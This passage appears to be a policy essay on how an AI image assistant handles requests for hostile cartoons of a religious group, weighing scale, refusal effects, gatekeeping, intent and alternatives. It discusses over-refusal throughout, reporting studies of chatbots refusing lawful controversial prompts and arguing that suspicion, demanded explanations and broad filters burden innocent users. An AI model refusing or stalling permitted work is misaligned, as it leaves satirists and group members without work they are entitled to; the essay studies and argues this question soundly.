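Anyone who wanted a hundred hostile cartoons of G used to need a cartoonist with the time to draw them. Daepp and colleagues conclude from their interviews that the main risk of AI propaganda is its efficiency, more than its realism. Propagandists can work in many languages and formats at once. They can also produce many slight variations of one message so that it seems to come from many people, a technique known as "AIPasta". This technique should also work for pictures.

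Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reply that the spread of content is probably less worrying for a chatbot than for a social network, because a chatbot shows its answer to one person. Spread is one of the six Rabat factors. Their point is fair for most requests but not for Request A, where the user has said that the picture is for a web page.

A better reply is that the argument is much stronger against the hundredth picture than against the first, so it supports limiting the number of pictures, or acting against accounts that keep asking, more than it supports refusing a single one.

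### How much refusing would achieve

The first objection to refusing is that the benefit is uncertain. Pictures that nobody believes may shift feelings a little, but researchers haven't shown that such pictures change how people treat a group. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang criticises the habit of asking whether people "really need better meme capabilities" when some will use them to hurt others. That question requires people to justify ordinary fun against a hypothetical worst case. Jang adds that developers rarely consider what is lost through inaction, because nobody sees the jokes and pictures that people never got to make.

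This is a good argument against a broad rule. If each correct refusal prevents only a little harm, many mistaken ones would outweigh the benefit. The argument is less persuasive about Request A, because a page urging G's removal offers little of the everyday delight that Jang wants to protect.

Refusal may also just send people elsewhere. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave eight AI models the same 64 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments. xAI's Grok 4 accepted all of them, while Alibaba's Qwen3 accepted 53%, which shows how much companies differ. Three of the eight were open-weight models, which people can download and run without a company checking their requests. The prompts asked for text, and their subjects were much milder than Request A, so the results don't show which image generators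 would draw the rats.

The effect of refusing depends on which users give up. An organised propagandist will download an open model, but a casual user with a grudge may not bother. If, to use an invented figure, 80 of every 100 refused users got their picture elsewhere, refusing would still prevent 20 pictures, though probably from the people who cared least. The argument against taking part doesn't depend on how many pictures are prevented, just as a sign painter can turn down a job knowing that another painter in town might accept it.

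### Who decides what people may mock

The political objection is harder to answer. If hundreds of millions of people write and draw with the help of a few assistants, the staff of a few companies gain more influence over public ridicule than any newspaper editor has had. Jang expressed a version of this worry from inside a lab, saying that lab employees shouldn't be "arbiters" of what people create. OpenAI also opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few".

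Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues warn that AI systems could become "algorithmic gatekeepers" of public debate. Seven of the eight companies they studied had rules on hate, but only Mistral's stated precisely which groups were protected. A company with a vague rule can start refusing more kinds of jokes without changing the rule's wording.

There is evidence that political pressure already affects what assistants produce. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression, which the Board suspects reflects "free speech infringements by proxy". Calvet-Bademunt (2026), in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, adds that many technology companies apply the same policies everywhere. One country's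 law against insulting its king could therefore limit jokes by users in other countries.

This is a strong reason to draw Request B, the head of government at the trough, and to distrust any list that lets leaders opt out of being drawn. It is a much weaker reason to draw Request A, because people can criticise the powerful as harshly as they like without drawing a religious group as vermin.

But a rule written for the rats could later be applied to the pig. A government that dislikes a cartoon can claim that it insults a whole people, and a company with a large market there may have a financial reason to agree. A narrow, published rule makes this easier to notice but can't prevent it, because the company can rewrite the rule. Lab staff would still be arbiters if their model drew everything, since their training would shape how it draws a "greedy" face, but they can at least limit that role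 by keeping the list of forbidden pictures short.

### Satirists and the people the rule protects

Mistaken refusals most affect people whose acceptable work resembles what an assistant should refuse. In their 2024 study, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt found that six chatbots refused more than 40% of prompts for controversial but lawful arguments and posts. The chatbots would often support one side of a dispute but not the other.

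Refusals had fallen by 2025, but unevenly. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted every request to set out the arguments for a position but only 58% of requests for a Facebook post promoting one. For GPT-5 the figures were 100% and 68%. These models are old now, and the study ran each prompt only once. Still, the pattern is bad for satirists, because a cartoon, like a Facebook post, takes a side and is meant to be shared.

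Members of G have their own reasons to request images that resemble hateful ones. A comedian may want to tease their family, and someone writing about a childhood of being called a rat may want to illustrate the taunt. A filter that blocks any image combining G with vermin would block the memoir's illustration as well as propaganda. Because hateful requests are so rare, even a fairly accurate filter may block more legitimate requests than hateful ones.

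A defender of refusal can say that this is a complaint about bad filters, since a rule that considers the target and the frame would allow the memoir. It would, but users still have to deal with the filter's mistakes. If members of G lose more from blocked jokes than they gain from blocked insults, the rule is failing the people it was written for. A developer could ask members of several groups whether they mind blocked jokes or allowed insults more, but shouldn't expect them to agree.

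### What the user intends

Intent needs separate treatment because an assistant often learns it only if the user volunteers it. Waldron notes that when hate speech laws mention hatred, they often refer to the hatred that the speech is meant to cause (its purpose), not the hatred that prompted it (its motive). Britain's Public Order Act 1986 covers threatening, abusive or insulting material if the person intends to stir up racial hatred or if the material is likely to do so in the circumstances, so someone can break that law without intending to stir up hatred.

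The same reasoning applies to a harder version of Request A, in which another user wants exactly the same rats, in G's religious dress, for a fable about greed. This user has no page and no grudge against G, but once the picture is online, anyone can copy it onto the page urging G's removal. The fable would work almost as well with the rats in waistcoats, so the assistant should decline to use G's dress for either user. It should still treat the fable writer's request as an ordinary drawing problem, without suspicion.

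The user's purpose matters more when the picture is innocent by itself. An assistant can draw plain rats in a granary for the fable. But if the user says the picture will go on the page with G's name underneath, the assistant would knowingly be illustrating the insult. It can refuse that request and still draw the same rats for other users.

| Picture requested | Hostile purpose stated | Harmless purpose stated | No purpose stated |
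|---|---|---|---|
| Rats in G's religious dress | Refuse | Offer rats in other clothes | Offer rats in other clothes |
| Plain rats | Refuse | Draw | Draw |

Users would soon learn to hide a hostile purpose. This would change little for the robed rats, because the assistant declines to draw the robes anyway, but it would unknowingly help some propagandists by drawing plain rats. That seems acceptable, since pictures of rats are easy to find and most of the harm comes from the caption.

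If a developer had the assistant treat silence about purpose as suspicious and demand an explanation, this would mostly inconvenience innocent users, because a propagandist can quickly invent a fable to justify the picture. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a borderline picture and 300 of them mean harm. If 150 of those 300 say so, the assistant can refuse them, and 150 of the remaining 850 requests are hostile, or about 18%. If all 300 keep quiet, the figure rises to 30%, and the 700 innocent users' requests look more suspicious even though those users have done nothing different.

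An assistant should therefore count a stated hostile purpose against a request, but not the absence of a stated purpose. It should give little weight to a harmless explanation unless that explanation changes the picture itself, as the museum's caption does in Request D.

### Responses short of refusal

An assistant can offer to aim the picture at something that people did. If a user's complaint is that the council approved a new temple too quickly, the assistant could draw councillors stamping the form with their eyes shut. This keeps the criticism without showing contempt for people who merely belong to G. On this view, even a harsh cartoon of an individual can be acceptable. In *The Harm in Hate Speech*, Waldron (2012) considers a newspaper cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist to be offensive, but not something the law should restrict. If the user has no complaint about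 anyone's conduct, though, the assistant is inventing a grievance for them. On a page like the one in Request A, one official from G can also come to represent everyone in G.

Adding a critical frame, such as the politician's spectacles with rats painted on them, makes the picture less likely to come across as an endorsement of the insult. But it can also reverse what the user meant, and people can crop some frames out. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues didn't count a text response as a refusal if it did what the user asked and added counterarguments. That is reasonable for text, where a reader can skip the counterarguments, but it fits images less well because viewers see the frame as part of the picture.

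The assistant could also leave out the robes, symbols and other markers that identify the group. This protects the group because viewers can't identify it from the picture alone, although someone could quickly add a caption that names it. Leaving out the markers would badly weaken satire, because viewers have to recognise what the joke is about. The assistant should say what it left out, so that the user can object or go elsewhere.

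Asking about purpose can prevent both mistaken refusals and accidental insults. OpenAI discourages questions meant to decide whether to refuse, but wants the assistant to ask clarifying questions, where appropriate, when it might misunderstand the task. "Who is the joke on?" is a normal question from an illustrator and sounds less suspicious than "Why do you want this?" Questions take time and can encourage users to lie. Users who mention belonging to G may also be questioned more, since models tend to ask for clarification more often when users state their identity.

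Acting on repeated use best addresses the worry about scale, because it targets the campaign rather than a single picture. According to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which reposts an OpenAI statement, the company's measures may include disabling an account, banning the same user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. This requires the company to track what people ask for, and a user banned by mistake loses far more than one picture. For example, a historian preparing an exhibition might request forty propaganda posters in a week. A person should review the requests before the company closes the account, and a temporary limit on images would be a gentler first step.

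| Response | Request A | Request C | Request F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at conduct, a policy or an office-holder | Worth offering if the user has a real complaint | Unnecessary, since it already targets a doctrine and its teachers | Could tease the user's own family instead |
| Add a critical frame | Reverses what the user wants | Unnecessary, since it is already criticism | Turns a joke into a lecture |
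| Leave out group markers | A caption undoes it | Hides which doctrine it mocks | Hides whose habits it teases |
| Ask about purpose | Pointless, since the user has stated it | Only to learn which teaching to mock | Only to learn which habit to tease |
| Act on repeated use | Yes, if the user keeps rewording the request | No | No |

The assistant should refuse Request A in a sentence or two and, if there seems to be a real dispute behind it, offer to draw the dispute instead. It shouldn't offer plain rats, because the user has already explained where they would go. It should draw Request C with the clergy in their vestments and the joke intact. If the user then asks for the priests to have the hooked noses of old racist cartoons, the assistant can refuse to add the noses and keep the rest.

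Request F needs no special handling as long as the joke is about dinners that go on for hours. If the user asks for something crueller, such as an image of everyone in G as dirty, the assistant could suggest drawing one particular uncle with gravy on his tie instead. The user still gets to tease someone, and the uncle can object in person.
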